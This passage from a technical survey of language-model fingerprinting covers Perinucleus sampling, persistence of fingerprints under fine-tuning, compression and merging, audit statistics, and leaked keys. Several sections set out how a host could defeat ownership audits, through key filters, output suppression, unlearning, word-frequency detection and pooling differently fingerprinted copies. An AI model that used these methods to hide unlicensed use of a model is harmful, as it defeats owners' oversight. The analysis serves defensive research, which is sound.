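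Some evidence suggests that natural keys are worth this trouble. Gloaguen and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the keys from several schemes, along with 1,000 ordinary queries, and asked it to judge whether each was part of a fingerprint check. It flagged the jumbled keys of Instructional Fingerprinting but none of the natural keys. It had only general instructions, though, so a host with leaked examples might do better.

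### Perinucleus sampling

Perinucleus sampling keeps the plain-English key and changes how the owner picks the response. It works like this:

1. The owner enters the key into the original model and ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely.
2. Starting at the top, the owner adds up the probabilities until they reach 80 per cent. The tokens counted so far are the "nucleus", a term from an older method of generating text that uses only these tokens.
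3. The owner takes the next k tokens on the list, just outside the nucleus. In the main experiments k is 3.
4. The owner secretly picks one of these k tokens, giving each the same chance. That token is the response.

For the garden question, the original model's probabilities might look like this, if each word is one token:

| Rank | Next word | Probability | Running total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
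| 1 | Ferns | 0.40 | 0.40 | nucleus |
| 2 | Hostas | 0.25 | 0.65 | nucleus |
| 3 | You | 0.17 | 0.82 | nucleus |
| 4 | Ivy | 0.05 | 0.87 | candidate |
| 5 | Foxgloves | 0.02 | 0.89 | candidate |
| 6 | Rhubarb | 0.01 | 0.90 | candidate |
| 7 | Mint | 0.009 | 0.909 | too unlikely |

The response is "Ivy", "Foxgloves" or "Rhubarb", with equal probability. All three make sense, but the model would rarely have started with any of them. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues give the example of a key that is a question about Germany's official language. The usual answer is "German" and the fingerprint response is "Deutsch".

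They think random responses do more damage because the model has to change more to learn them. The odds of a word are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. Raising the probability of "Rhubarb" from 0.01 to 0.95 multiplies its odds by about 1,900. A random word such as "quarterback" might start at one in a billion, and raising it to 0.95 would multiply its odds by about 19 billion. Models work with the natural logarithms of such numbers, so the change is about 7.5 for "Rhubarb" and roughly three times as much, 23.7, for "quarterback".

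The 80 per cent threshold is a compromise. If the owner stopped at 50 per cent, the nucleus would contain only "Ferns" and "Hostas", and "You" would become a candidate. "You" would be a poor response because the original model already opens with it 17 per cent of the time. A very high threshold leaves only very unlikely words. With 1,024 fingerprints, utility changed little for thresholds up to 90 per cent and fell sharply above that.

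The number of candidates involves a similar tradeoff. More candidates make chance matches rarer but bring in less likely words. Utility stayed level up to about ten candidates. With thousands, the responses were close to random, which reduced the model's utility.

For a longer response, the owner picks only the first token this way and lets the model write the rest, so the response reads naturally after its unusual start. Lengthening these responses reduced the model's utility less than lengthening random ones did.

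### Two safeguards during training

Fingerprint training can also change answers that have nothing to do with the keys. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues use two safeguards against this.

The first is weight averaging. After each training step, the owner moves every weight most of the way back to its original value:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ) θ̃ₜ + λ θ₀

θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ̃ₜ for the weights just after the training step, and λ for the strength of the pull, which was 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B. If a weight starts at 2.00 and the first step moves it to 2.40, averaging brings it back to 2.10. If every later step also raises it by 0.40, it will never get past about 2.13. A weight can move far from its original value only if training keeps making large changes in the same direction.

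This has the same effect as a penalty on distance from the original model. Let d be the difference between the current and original weights, g the gradient (the direction in which the training sum rises fastest) and η the step size. The update is then

d → (1 − λ)(d − ηg) = d − (1 − λ)η [g + λd / ((1 − λ)η)]

The right-hand side is an ordinary training step with a smaller step size on the original sum plus a penalty proportional to the square of d. The penalty is therefore smaller for a small change to many weights than for a large change to a few.

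The second safeguard, a common one, is to mix ordinary text into the training data. Here the original model generated that text, which made up a quarter of the data, so training also taught the model to keep writing as it did before while it learned the fingerprints.

### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues compared Perinucleus to random keys and to plain-English keys with random responses. They used both safeguards for all three, so the differences come from the keys and responses, not the training method. They ran each experiment three times.

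With Perinucleus, utility stayed close to the original model's up to 24,576 fingerprints. The graph's caption describes a low loss of utility, which is more accurate than the phrase "without degrading the model's utility" in the paper's abstract.

The advantage over random responses also held for Llama models with one and three billion weights. Gemma, Mistral and the chat version of Llama lost more, about 5 per cent of their original scores, which would take a model from 60 to 57. Owners might hesitate to accept that loss, because a three-point gain is often a selling point for a new model.

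To measure persistence, the researchers trained the fingerprinted model further on Alpaca's general instructions, then entered each key and checked whether the model's most probable next token was still the response. Perinucleus fingerprints survived better than the other two designs. When the model held 8,192 of them, over 60 per cent still worked after this training.

That was a large improvement on earlier work. Cheng and colleagues had found that a model with about seven billion weights could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy. When the model held up to 2,000, at least about half survived further training, so an owner who started with 2,000 would have had roughly 1,000 left.

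The persistence results only go up to 8,192 fingerprints, a third of the headline figure of 24,576. If 60 per cent of the 24,576 also survived, the owner would have about 14,700 working fingerprints. The true figure is probably lower, because fingerprints get weaker on average as a model holds more of them.

### What the benchmarks leave out

These experiments measure utility as a model's average score on the six benchmarks of the original Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The benchmarks test school science (ARC), everyday common sense (HellaSwag), academic subjects (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) and school maths (GSM8K).

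Only the maths test requires the model to write out an answer. The other five check which of several given options the model assigns the highest probability. A model could start to write worse prose and still rank those options correctly. For example, Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark lowered the quality of French answers much more than it lowered scores on a French benchmark.

A model with 4,096 Perinucleus fingerprints used some of the response words too often when it wrote freely, which is a sign of a change that the benchmarks missed.

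A benchmark average can also miss damage that is confined to a few queries. Suppose each fingerprint spoils the answer to one ordinary query in ten million, because the query happens to resemble the key. Together, 24,576 fingerprints would spoil about one answer in 400. This would lower the average by a quarter of a point at most, which is too little to notice, but a service with a million queries a day would give nearly 2,500 spoiled answers in that time.

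The six benchmarks also don't cover programming, languages other than English, long documents, or tool use. They don't test whether a chat model still refuses dangerous requests, which an owner would want to check because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken such refusals.

In an outside test of utility, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026, *The Shape of Ownership*) put 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints into a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. Its average score was two points higher than before. A score near 50 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of five points, so the test rules out a severe loss of quality but not a modest one.

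### Conflicting results on further training

Sun and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on four other datasets, one at a time: Alpaca, Dolly, maths problems, and conversations in French. None of the 1,024 fingerprints worked after training on any of them. Perinucleus had also failed nearly all of Gloaguen and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

The two results, zero out of 1,024 fingerprints and over 60 per cent of 8,192, are hard to reconcile, but the experiments differed in several ways. Only 67 per cent of the fingerprints worked in the small Qwen model even before further training, so it hadn't learned them well. Sun and colleagues also put fingerprints into a Qwen model with seven billion weights, where 99.8 per cent worked, but they didn't include that model in the fine-tuning test.

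They also trained the fingerprints differently. They changed the model through a small add-on to its weights and took the ordinary text from Dolly rather than the model's own writing. They don't mention weight averaging. They counted a fingerprint only if the service's answer matched the expected response exactly, whereas Nasery, Hayase and colleagues checked a single token. If the expected responses were long, many answers may have started correctly but failed to match later on.

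The choice of keys may explain one of the four failures. Sun and colleagues used the first 1,024 instructions in the Dolly dataset as their keys, and Dolly includes a normal answer to each instruction. Further training on Dolly would therefore have taught the model normal answers to those keys. An owner can avoid this by choosing keys that aren't in public datasets, which hosts often use for training.

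The kind of training also affects how many fingerprints survive. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues found that training on maths did less damage to fingerprints than training on general instructions. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) reports the same for a different scheme: in a model with nine billion weights, the share of fingerprints that survived was 6.1 percentage points higher after maths training than after training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The one round of fine-tuning that Perinucleus survived in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests was also on maths. A likely reason is that maths problems use a narrower part of the model. A host that adapts a model to a single field may therefore erase fewer fingerprints than one that retrains it as a general assistant.

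These negative results come from teams promoting rival schemes, who had less reason to tune Perinucleus carefully. Still, an owner who applied the published idea less carefully than the original team did might well get the same result.

### System prompts, temperature and compression

Hosts also make many changes that involve no training. The most common is adding a system prompt, which can change how answers begin and so make the strict matching rule fail.

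When Nasery, Hayase and colleagues added system prompts, detection fell to about 55 per cent. Using varied system prompts in the fingerprint training, as Chain and Hash does, brought it back to 98 per cent.

Sun and colleagues tested 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints in three models under many such changes. The table shows the share that still worked.

| Change | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
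|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 99.8% | 75% |
| Temperature of 1 | 60% | 99.8% | 73% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 47% | 99.8% | 69% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.2% | 53% | 13% |
| A fifth of the weights removed | 35% | 99.6% | 49% |
| Half of the weights removed | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Told to acknowledge the question first | 18% | 21% | 35% |
| Told to advertise the service first | 13% | 10% | 3% |
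| Told to think step by step | 0% | 5% | 54% |

Their audit needed about 401 matches, or 39 per cent. It failed in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system prompt, including one prompt that the table leaves out. They don't describe training Perinucleus with system prompts, so these figures show how it performs without that training. They did train Chain and Hash that way, and between five and ten of its ten fingerprints worked under the same prompts. That supports the finding that the training helps, although the two schemes also differ in other ways.

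Temperature made little difference. A model that gives the fingerprint response a probability of 0.99 will nearly always produce it, even at a higher temperature. The larger Qwen model seems to have given its responses probabilities that high, which would also explain why it held up so well under mild compression. Such a high probability also lets a host find and suppress the response without knowing the key.

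Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with eight billion weights failed the audit after losing a fifth of its weights, while Sun and colleagues' slightly smaller Qwen model kept nearly all its fingerprints. Gloaguen and colleagues' smallest model, with one billion weights, passed under two of three system prompts, while the two larger ones passed under none. How thoroughly each model had learned its fingerprints probably mattered more than its size.

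### Merging with another model

A host can merge two models by averaging their weights, often to combine their skills. A rough calculation suggests that Perinucleus responses should withstand this better than random ones. Before fingerprinting, "Ferns" was 40 times as likely as "Rhubarb". Afterwards, using the same figures as before, "Rhubarb" is about 48 times as likely as "Ferns". If the host blends the fingerprinted model equally with the original, and the logarithm of this ratio ends up halfway between its values in the two models, "Rhubarb" would still be just ahead, by 1.09 to one. A response that started at one in a billion would be far behind.

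Real models are less tidy than this example, and the other model may have been trained quite differently. The margin can also be thin. In the example, "Ferns" would win if the host gave the original model 60 per cent of the weight instead of half.

### Why nobody knows the limit

Cheng and colleagues call the greatest number of fingerprints a model can hold its "fingerprint capacity", and describe finding it as an important open problem. It appears to remain unsolved, and no work from 2026 seems to have gone beyond 24,576 fingerprints or proved an upper limit.

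The model doesn't seem to be short of storage space. Choosing one of three candidates takes about 1.6 bits of information, so the responses to 24,576 keys take about 39,000 bits, or about two pages of text. That is one bit for every 200,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B. The model must also learn to recognise the keys, but the harder problem is probably interference. Learning each new fingerprint slightly changes weights that the model uses for everything else, including the other fingerprints. No accepted theory predicts how fast this damage builds up.

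The supply of distinct keys could run out before the model loses quality. The published recipe starts each key with one of 10,000 common words, so a set of 24,576 keys has about two and a half per word. A model writing at low temperature tends to repeat itself, and keys that start with the same word may be nearly identical. Two such keys with different responses would interfere with each other, so a much larger set might need a more varied recipe.

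Capacity also depends on the conditions an owner sets. If the only condition is a small loss on six benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B can hold at least 24,576 fingerprints. If more than 60 per cent must also survive training on Alpaca, the experiments support 8,192. Even 1,024 was too many for the small Qwen model as Sun and colleagues trained it, since a third of them didn't work from the start. None of these experiments used a model with more than about nine billion weights, although the models that owners most want to protect are often far larger. All these figures apply only if the host doesn't alter the model's answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues showed that a host who alters them can suppress these fingerprints with little loss of quality.

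Gloaguen and colleagues conclude from their tests that adding more pairs is not enough to make a fingerprint robust. Their watermark avoids the capacity problem because it doesn't rely on separate pairs. Sun and colleagues take a similar approach in PROSE, which trains a model to end its answers on one subject with one of four secret sentence patterns. One pattern for maths produces endings such as "The result comes to 42 after the values are added." After further training on the same four datasets that had erased the Perinucleus fingerprints, 87 to 99 per cent of answers on the chosen subject still followed a secret pattern.

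As with the watermark, all the questions depend on the same secret. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a host that worked out some of the patterns could remove them by filtering or rewriting its answers.

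## Does a larger number of fingerprints raise the host's cost?

More fingerprints make more work for a host that has to learn and block keys one at a time. They add much less work for a host that can stop most keys with a single filter or one change to all its answers. How much the owner gains depends on how many keys still work and how often an innocent service matches by chance.

### A simple model of an audit

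No published paper uses the model below. It is simple arithmetic, and it assumes that each key works or fails independently of the others. If a service really runs the fingerprinted model, the probability that a key produces the expected response is

e = s(1 − a)(1 − d)(1 − u)

where

- s is persistence, the share of fingerprints that survive further training
- a is the share of the tested keys that the host already knows and blocks
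- d is the share of fresh keys that its input filter catches
- u is the share of the remaining responses that its output suppression removes.

With 60 per cent persistence, e is about 0.22 if the host knows a tenth of the keys, filters out a fifth of the rest and suppresses half of the remaining responses. This calculation assumes that a key the host has stopped never matches, which is realistic because the host can query its own copy of the model with the key and avoid the answer it gets.

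Let f be the rate at which an innocent service matches by chance. An audit can work only if e is above f. Suppose the owner sets the pass mark halfway between them. Wu and colleagues prove, for their own scheme, that the probability of missing a guilty host is then at most

exp(−n(e − f)²/2)

and that the same limit applies to accusing an innocent one. The number of keys an audit needs therefore grows roughly as 1/(e − f)². For an error rate of at most 1 per cent, a gap of 0.5 takes 37 keys and a gap of 0.1 takes 921.

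Wu and colleagues also measured both rates, with 20 multiple-choice keys for each of four protected models. The last column shows the result of applying their formula to the averages.

| Protected model | Average match rate of its descendants (e) | Average match rate of unrelated models (f) | Keys for at most 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 68% | 10% | 28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 67% | 31% | 72 |
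| Mistral 7B | 43% | 16% | 127 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 29% | 339 |

The formula errs on the side of too many keys, so fewer may be enough. In the main test, 20 keys ranked every descendant above every unrelated model for three of the four models. For Llama 3, which has the smallest gap, a randomly chosen descendant outscored a randomly chosen unrelated model about 94 per cent of the time. For Qwen3-1.7B Base, accuracy improved quickly between five and ten keys and then levelled off. Extra keys therefore helped little where the gap was wide, but Llama 3 could have benefited from more.

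### Where the bound on false accusations comes from

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues prove the limit on false accusations given earlier, exp(−(2/n)(m − n/k)²), for an owner who secretly draws each response from k candidates. The proof has four steps:

1. An innocent model's answer can't depend on the secret draw, so it matches each key with a probability of at most 1/k. Let S be the number of matches among n keys. Its average is at most n/k.
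2. For any positive number λ, S reaches m exactly when exp(λS) reaches exp(λm). A positive quantity can reach x times its average at most 1/x of the time. The probability that S reaches m is therefore at most the average of exp(λS) divided by exp(λm).
3. The draws are independent, so the average of exp(λS) is a product of n averages, one for each key. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, limits each of these to exp(λ/k + λ²/8). The probability is then at most exp(nλ²/8 − λ(m − n/k)).
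4. Choosing λ = 4(m − n/k)/n makes this as small as possible and gives the published formula.

The owner's randomness guarantees the independence in step 3, so the limit holds however an innocent model behaves. Nothing similar guarantees that a guilty host's failures are independent, so an owner can be much surer of avoiding a false accusation than of catching a guilty host.

The limit assumes that the owner draws the responses honestly. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues suggest computing the draw from a hash of the key and a secret encoding key, much as Chain and Hash does, so that an owner can't pick responses to fit somebody else's model.

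With three candidates, the guarantee allows f to be as high as one third. Real models match far less often. In a test of 1,024 Perinucleus keys, most of the public models without fingerprints gave the expected response a probability below 0.1 on most keys. Another test compared six fingerprinted models, some with further training, with 14 others. Ten keys were enough to tell the two groups apart well under several ways of picking words.

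An owner who wants a guarantee of 0.1 can use ten candidates instead of three, with no visible loss of utility at 1,024 fingerprints. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues report no large loss below 100 candidates, though less likely responses tend to persist less well.

### How many audits 8,192 keys allow

Suppose an owner has put 8,192 Perinucleus fingerprints into a model, uses each key once, and can count on 60 per cent of the fingerprints to survive further training. If the host does nothing beyond that training, e is 0.6. The table gives exact probabilities, which are lower than the limits above.

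| | f = 1/3, strict audit | f = 1/3, smaller audit | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys per audit (n) | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Matches required (m) | 100 | 50 | 8 |
| Chance of missing a guilty host | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance of accusing an innocent one | under 1 in a million | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Audits from 8,192 keys | 40 | 81 | 409 |

The last design uses fewer keys per audit than the strict one, so the owner gets about ten times as many audits, but a factor of about two comes from accepting more errors. At equal reliability, lowering f from one third to 0.1 gives the owner five times as many audits.

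The chance of a false accusation also grows with the number of audits. If an owner ran all 409 small audits on innocent services, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 16 per cent. Requiring nine matches instead of eight would cut this to about 2 per cent, but each audit would then miss a guilty host about 6 per cent of the time.

With 8,192 single-use keys, the licensing platform that Cheng and colleagues propose could check a host 22 times a day for a year.

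Adding fingerprints doesn't always buy more audits, because persistence falls as a model holds more of them. Cheng and colleagues measured this after further training on general instructions, using an earlier scheme than Perinucleus:

| Fingerprints inserted | Fingerprints that survived | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
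| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

Going from 2,048 to 8,192 fingerprints added only 209 that survived the host's training. The verifier can't tell which keys the training has erased, so it spends most of its queries on erased ones. If f were 0.1, then under the 1/(e − f)² rule the owner would get about 24 times as many audits from 1,024 fingerprints as from 8,192. That scheme used random English words as responses, so f was probably close to zero, in which case the extra fingerprints would have helped a little.

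Persistence falls more slowly with Perinucleus, from 77 per cent with 1,024 fingerprints to just over 60 per cent with 8,192. By the same rule, eight times as many fingerprints give the owner about four and a half times as many audits at f = 0.1, and three times as many at f = 1/3.

Improving persistence can help an audit as much as adding keys. With 1,024 fingerprints, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues raised persistence from 77 to 97 per cent by leaving out the two training safeguards described earlier, though this lowered the benchmark average from 61.1 to 58.0. At f = 1/3, the higher persistence would halve the number of keys an audit needs.

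The owner can also rank the keys by the probability the fingerprinted model assigns to each one's response and send the highest-ranked first, since these are the most likely to survive. But they are also the easiest to suppress for a host that looks for suspiciously confident responses.

### When half the keys leak

Suppose half of the 8,192 keys leak and the host blocks every leaked key. If the verifier knows which keys leaked, it sends only the other 4,096. The match rate stays at 0.6, but the verifier can run only half as many audits: 20 with the strict design or 204 with the 20-key design.

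If the verifier doesn't know which keys leaked, half of the keys it sends are useless and e drops to 0.3. That is below one third, so no audit can meet the worst-case guarantee, however many keys it uses. At f = 0.1, the 20-key audit catches the host only 23 per cent of the time. The owner can restore the earlier reliability by using 100 keys per audit and requiring 22 matches, but then has enough keys for only 81 audits, over a hundred fewer than if the verifier knew which keys had leaked.

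A verifier knows which keys it has already sent, but it may not know that a colleague has sold some or that a host has found some in the weights. Records of who holds which keys would help. Suppose ten people hold equal shares and five of them have sold theirs. A verifier could send 20 keys from one share, then 20 from the next, and stop at the first batch with eight matches. It would need fewer than 40 keys on average, against 100 if it mixed the shares together. Each extra batch raises the chance of a false accusation, but only to about 0.4 per cent after ten batches.

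Leaked keys can also help the host damage keys that haven't leaked. When Wu and colleagues trained a model against leaked fingerprints, about 40 per cent of the unleaked fingerprints in their original design stopped giving the expected answer. Scattering the added tokens through the question cut this to 17 or 18 per cent. If a host could disable about 40 per cent of unleaked Perinucleus keys, e for fresh keys would fall from 0.6 to 0.36. An audit would then need about four times as many keys at f = 0.1. At f = 1/3, it would need about 100 times as many, which is more than the owner has.

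### When more keys don't help

A good input filter can make any number of keys useless. If it catches 90 per cent of fresh keys, e falls from 0.6 to 0.06, which is below an f of 0.1. The guilty host would then produce about one match in an audit with 20 keys and about 120 in an audit with 2,000 keys, where an innocent service could produce 200. Sending more keys therefore makes the audit more likely to clear the guilty host.

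The table shows the share of surviving fingerprints that a host must stop, by any combination of methods, to prevent any audit from working. Persistence is again 60 per cent.

| Chance-match rate f | Share the host must stop |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 98.3% |
| 0.001 | 99.8% |

Lowering f is therefore the better defence against a strong filter. If f were 0.01, the owner could still catch the host whose filter stops 90 per cent of keys by sending 300 keys and requiring 11 matches. That audit would miss the host about 3 per cent of the time and accuse an innocent service about 0.03 per cent of the time. An owner with 8,192 keys could run it 27 times. The owner could guarantee an f of 0.01 by drawing each response from 100 candidates, though this might reduce utility and persistence.

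Here, having many keys to catch does make the host's task harder, because a filter that catches 90 per cent of them is no longer good enough. To catch more, the host would normally have to flag more ordinary queries too.

### When more keys do help

More keys help most when chance matches are very rare, because the host then has to stop nearly every response. Suppose every fingerprint survives further training and suppression works 95 per cent of the time. If its failures are independent, the chance that it stops all of 100 responses is

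0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

With 60 per cent persistence, the host's chance of escaping rises to about 5 per cent. Another 100 keys would lower it to 0.2 per cent.

A single match is enough to show that the host is using the fingerprinted model only if f, the chance that an innocent service matches any given key, is practically zero. If f is 1 in 1,000, an innocent service tested on 100 keys has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one match.

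Chain and Hash comes close to this case, since suppression stopped about 95 per cent of its fingerprints. The rest were detected only under the looser rule, which accepts the fingerprint's response anywhere in the answer. These responses are everyday words, so an innocent service will sometimes give them too. If that happened 2 per cent of the time, an audit would need about 1,000 keys and 37 matches to be as reliable as the 20-key audit above.

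An owner would have trouble adding 1,000 such pairs without reducing the model's utility, because their responses are unrelated to the questions and utility began to fall above about 256 pairs of that kind. Perinucleus allows thousands of fingerprints, but its more plausible responses make chance matches more likely. The owner has to weigh the number of fingerprints against the strength of the evidence each provides.

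Another option is to train the model on more than one response per key. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues used two, so that the two most probable first words would both be fingerprint responses. This improved detection when the host raised the temperature. It might also work against a host that skips only the most probable word, but not against one that blocks several. If the verifier accepts either response, the guaranteed limit on chance matches doubles to 2/k.

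### Keys that fail together

All these figures for catching a guilty host assume that each fingerprint is suppressed independently of the others, which is doubtful. If a suppression method stops either every fingerprint in a model or none, and it succeeds on 95 per cent of models, the host has a 95 per cent chance of escaping 100 keys, compared with 0.6 per cent under independence.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that keys made from the same model, template and dataset may succeed or fail together. They recommend using an "effective sample size", meaning the number of independent keys that would give as much information. If every pair of keys has a correlation of ρ, the standard formula for n keys is

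n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.05, 200 keys are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, and adding more keys cannot raise that number above 20. With a correlation of 0.01, 200 keys are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, and the limit is 100.

A single decision by the host to train the model further, merge it with another or add a system prompt tends to affect many fingerprints at once. For example, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues merged a model holding 1,024 fingerprints with the chat version of the same model. With equal weights, 61 per cent of the fingerprints survived, but only 11 per cent did when the fingerprinted model had a fifth of the weight.

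A large training set can also contain only one real secret. *DNF* uses 3,000 training examples in one of its two sets, but the expected response is always "I AM A LIVE". A verifier won't run out of keys, because it can write new ones in the same style, but a host that learns the response can block them all.

Adding different kinds of fingerprint should make their failures less correlated, because one method is less likely to stop them all. But an owner can't add kinds as easily as keys. If a host has a 95 per cent chance of completely defeating each of three unrelated schemes, it still has an 86 per cent chance of defeating all three. A combination is more effective when the host's methods for defeating the different schemes interfere with each other or together cause a large loss of utility.

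### Costs per key and costs paid once

The number of fingerprints affects the difficulty of some attacks more than others. The table sorts the methods from earlier sections by what makes them harder for the host.

| Host's method | Effect of more fingerprints on its cost |
|---|---|
| Looking up exact known keys | One more entry for each leaked key |
| Blocking rewordings of known keys | More false alarms for each leaked key |
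| Training the model to forget separate pairs | More training for each leaked pair |
| Filtering out a recognisable kind of key | Little or none |
| Suppressing overconfident answers | Little or none |
| Running several models together | None, though every query costs more |
| Blocking one response shared by all keys | None |

Even the burdens on the host that grow with each leaked key are small. A list of 8,192 short keys takes less than a megabyte. In the earlier examples, blocking rewordings of 10,000 known keys also caught about 1% of ordinary queries, and sending that share of queries to a cheaper model lowered the service's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

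Unlearning would probably also take little compute compared with training a model from scratch. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues usually needed only a few passes over the fingerprints to train them in, and a host that knows the pairs might need a similar amount of training to weaken them. Some schemes could take even less, since Xiong and colleagues found that forgetting one pair could defeat an entire set of similar fingerprints.

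The host's harder task is learning the keys. An owner who embeds more fingerprints and keeps them secret forces the host to wait for more audits, find more sellers or trade with more hosts. Evading detection by blocking known keys alone then takes more effort, which gives the host more reason to use a method that works on all keys at once.

Extra fingerprints can't force a host to lose more utility than it would lose by using the least damaging such method. For Perinucleus, the measured loss of utility from suppression was under 5 per cent. If that result also holds for thousands of fingerprints, a host would never need to lose much more than that, whether the owner had embedded 1,000 or 20,000.

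### Do more fingerprints make detection easier?

Adding fingerprints may also give the host more to learn from. For example, the model with 4,096 Perinucleus fingerprints overused some response words. Some of its fingerprints probably shared a response word, and training many keys towards one word could make the model use it too often even when nobody sends a key.

Many response words are common in any English text, so Nasery, Contente and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the fingerprinted model's text and in text from a model without fingerprints. The response words stood out most when they looked only at words that the fingerprinted model used more often. A host could make the same comparison with another language model, without needing any keys.

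The leak probably grows with the number of fingerprints. If 4,096 responses were spread evenly over 1,000 different words, each word would belong to about four fingerprints. With 24,576 responses, each word would belong to about 25, and blocking one word would stop all 25. But the published analysis covers only one number of fingerprints, so it doesn't show how fast the leak grows. It also doesn't give the share of responses a host could find this way, or the number of words it would block that belong to no fingerprint. Blocking common words would make the service's answers worse.

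An owner could reduce the leak by limiting how many fingerprints share a response. The owner has to apply this limit before the secret draw, for instance by discarding any key with an overused word among its candidates. Discarding responses after the draw would make some candidates more likely than others and weaken the guarantee against false accusations.

More fingerprints can also give the host more examples for training an input filter. If half of 8,192 keys leak, the host can train the filter on 4,096 real keys. These examples help the host most if the owner has privately changed the published recipe. At f = 0.1, the filter would have to catch 83 per cent of the remaining keys to defeat every audit, but any smaller improvement in detection still makes audits more demanding for the owner.

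A host that looks for overconfident answers might miss more of the fingerprints in a larger set, because they are weaker on average. But further training erases weaker fingerprints more easily, so the owner may gain on u and lose on s. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### What researchers have tested at scale

Nasery, Contente and colleagues evaluated ten schemes with at most 128 fingerprints per model. Even if suppression stopped all 128, the true survival rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 2,000 keys would produce about 46 matches. That would be strong evidence if an innocent service matched one key in 1,000, but worthless if it matched one in ten. The evaluation therefore can't show whether thousands of keys would overcome suppression.

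The researchers also measured the loss of utility from each attack on the original models, not the fingerprinted ones. This separates the effect of the attack from the effect of the fingerprints, but it doesn't show how an attack would affect a model already altered by thousands of fingerprints.

Tests of leaked keys are even smaller. Wu and colleagues ran the only published experiment that appears to vary what leaks. They put 20 fingerprints in each model, five from each of four subjects, and leaked ten by default. In other versions, they varied how many subjects the leaked keys came from and the ratio of ordinary questions to leaked keys in the host's training data (1:1 or 10:1).

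Most unleaked keys survived, which is encouraging for owners, but Wu and colleagues found their fingerprints in an existing model rather than training them into it. Ten unleaked keys are also weak evidence about the thousands that would remain after a leak from a large set. Most other work doesn't consider leaks. *Construction-Driven Injection*, from July 2026, still assumes that the host may suspect a fingerprint but doesn't know its form or content.

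## What if several hosts compare their copies?

A coalition of hosts with differently fingerprinted copies of a model can find keys by looking for queries on which the copies disagree.

Suppose host A's copy has the rhubarb fingerprint and host B's doesn't. The hosts run a service together and send every query to both copies. When a verifier asks what to plant beside a north-facing wall, A's copy answers "Rhubarb" and B's answers "Ferns". The hosts have good reason to suspect that the question is a key, although nobody leaked it. They can send the verifier B's answer and add the question to their list of known keys.

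The copies will also disagree about some ordinary queries, because fingerprint training changes each copy slightly. If "Ferns" and "Hostas" are almost equally likely, a tiny change can put either one first. The hosts can dismiss most of these cases by comparing the probabilities. A's copy gives "Rhubarb" a probability of 0.95 and B's gives it 0.01, and ordinary queries should rarely produce such a large gap.

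A single company could act as a coalition by signing up under different names to get several copies. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) therefore treats anyone who holds several copies as several users.

### Voting and refusing

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues consider three ways for a coalition to respond to a query. In majority voting, the coalition gives the answer that most copies produce. In minority voting, it gives the answer that the fewest produce. The third way is to refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree.

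If each fingerprint is in only one copy, three hosts can stop every fingerprint by majority voting or by refusing to answer when their copies disagree. Minority voting would fail because the service would give the fingerprint response every time, so it makes sense only if copies share fingerprints. The table shows what a verifier receives from three pooled copies, assuming the copies without the fingerprint all give the same ordinary answer.

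| Copies with the fingerprint | Majority voting | Minority voting | Refusing on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary answer | ordinary answer | ordinary answer |
| One | ordinary answer | fingerprint response | refusal |
| Two | fingerprint response | ordinary answer | refusal |
| All three | fingerprint response | fingerprint response | fingerprint response |

Running several copies costs more. Cheng and colleagues estimate that a coalition of c hosts pays at least c times the normal cost if it refuses to answer when the copies disagree, and at least c/2 times if it uses majority voting. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues conclude that only small coalitions would be worthwhile. But the real cost may be lower, because Perinucleus responses are usually a single token at the start of the answer, so the hosts could compare just the first few words and let one copy write the rest.

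### Sharing fingerprints between copies

If every copy had the same fingerprints, comparing them would reveal nothing, but the owner couldn't tell the hosts apart. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues propose a compromise in which the owner makes M fingerprints and puts each one into each copy with probability p. Because these choices are independent, the owner can make a new copy whenever a host signs up, without changing the earlier ones.

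To investigate a service, the verifier sends all M keys. Each time the service gives the expected response, every copy with that fingerprint gets one point. The owner then accuses the host whose copy has the most points.

If a host acts alone, its copy scores Mp on average. Any other copy has each of those Mp fingerprints with probability p, so it scores about Mp². (The paper prints N, the number of copies, in place of M, which seems to be a slip.)

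The researchers simulated this with 2,048 copies, coalitions of three and p = 0.243. Once M was above 2,048, the method almost always identified a member of the coalition, both against the three strategies and against a fourth that they designed to be as evasive as possible. At M = 2,048, each copy has about 500 fingerprints, far fewer than Llama-3.1-8B can hold.

The table gives the average scores for M = 2,048, which follow from the definitions if every fingerprint works.

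| What the service does | Fingerprint responses | Score of each guilty copy | Average innocent copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one copy | 498 | 498 | 121 |
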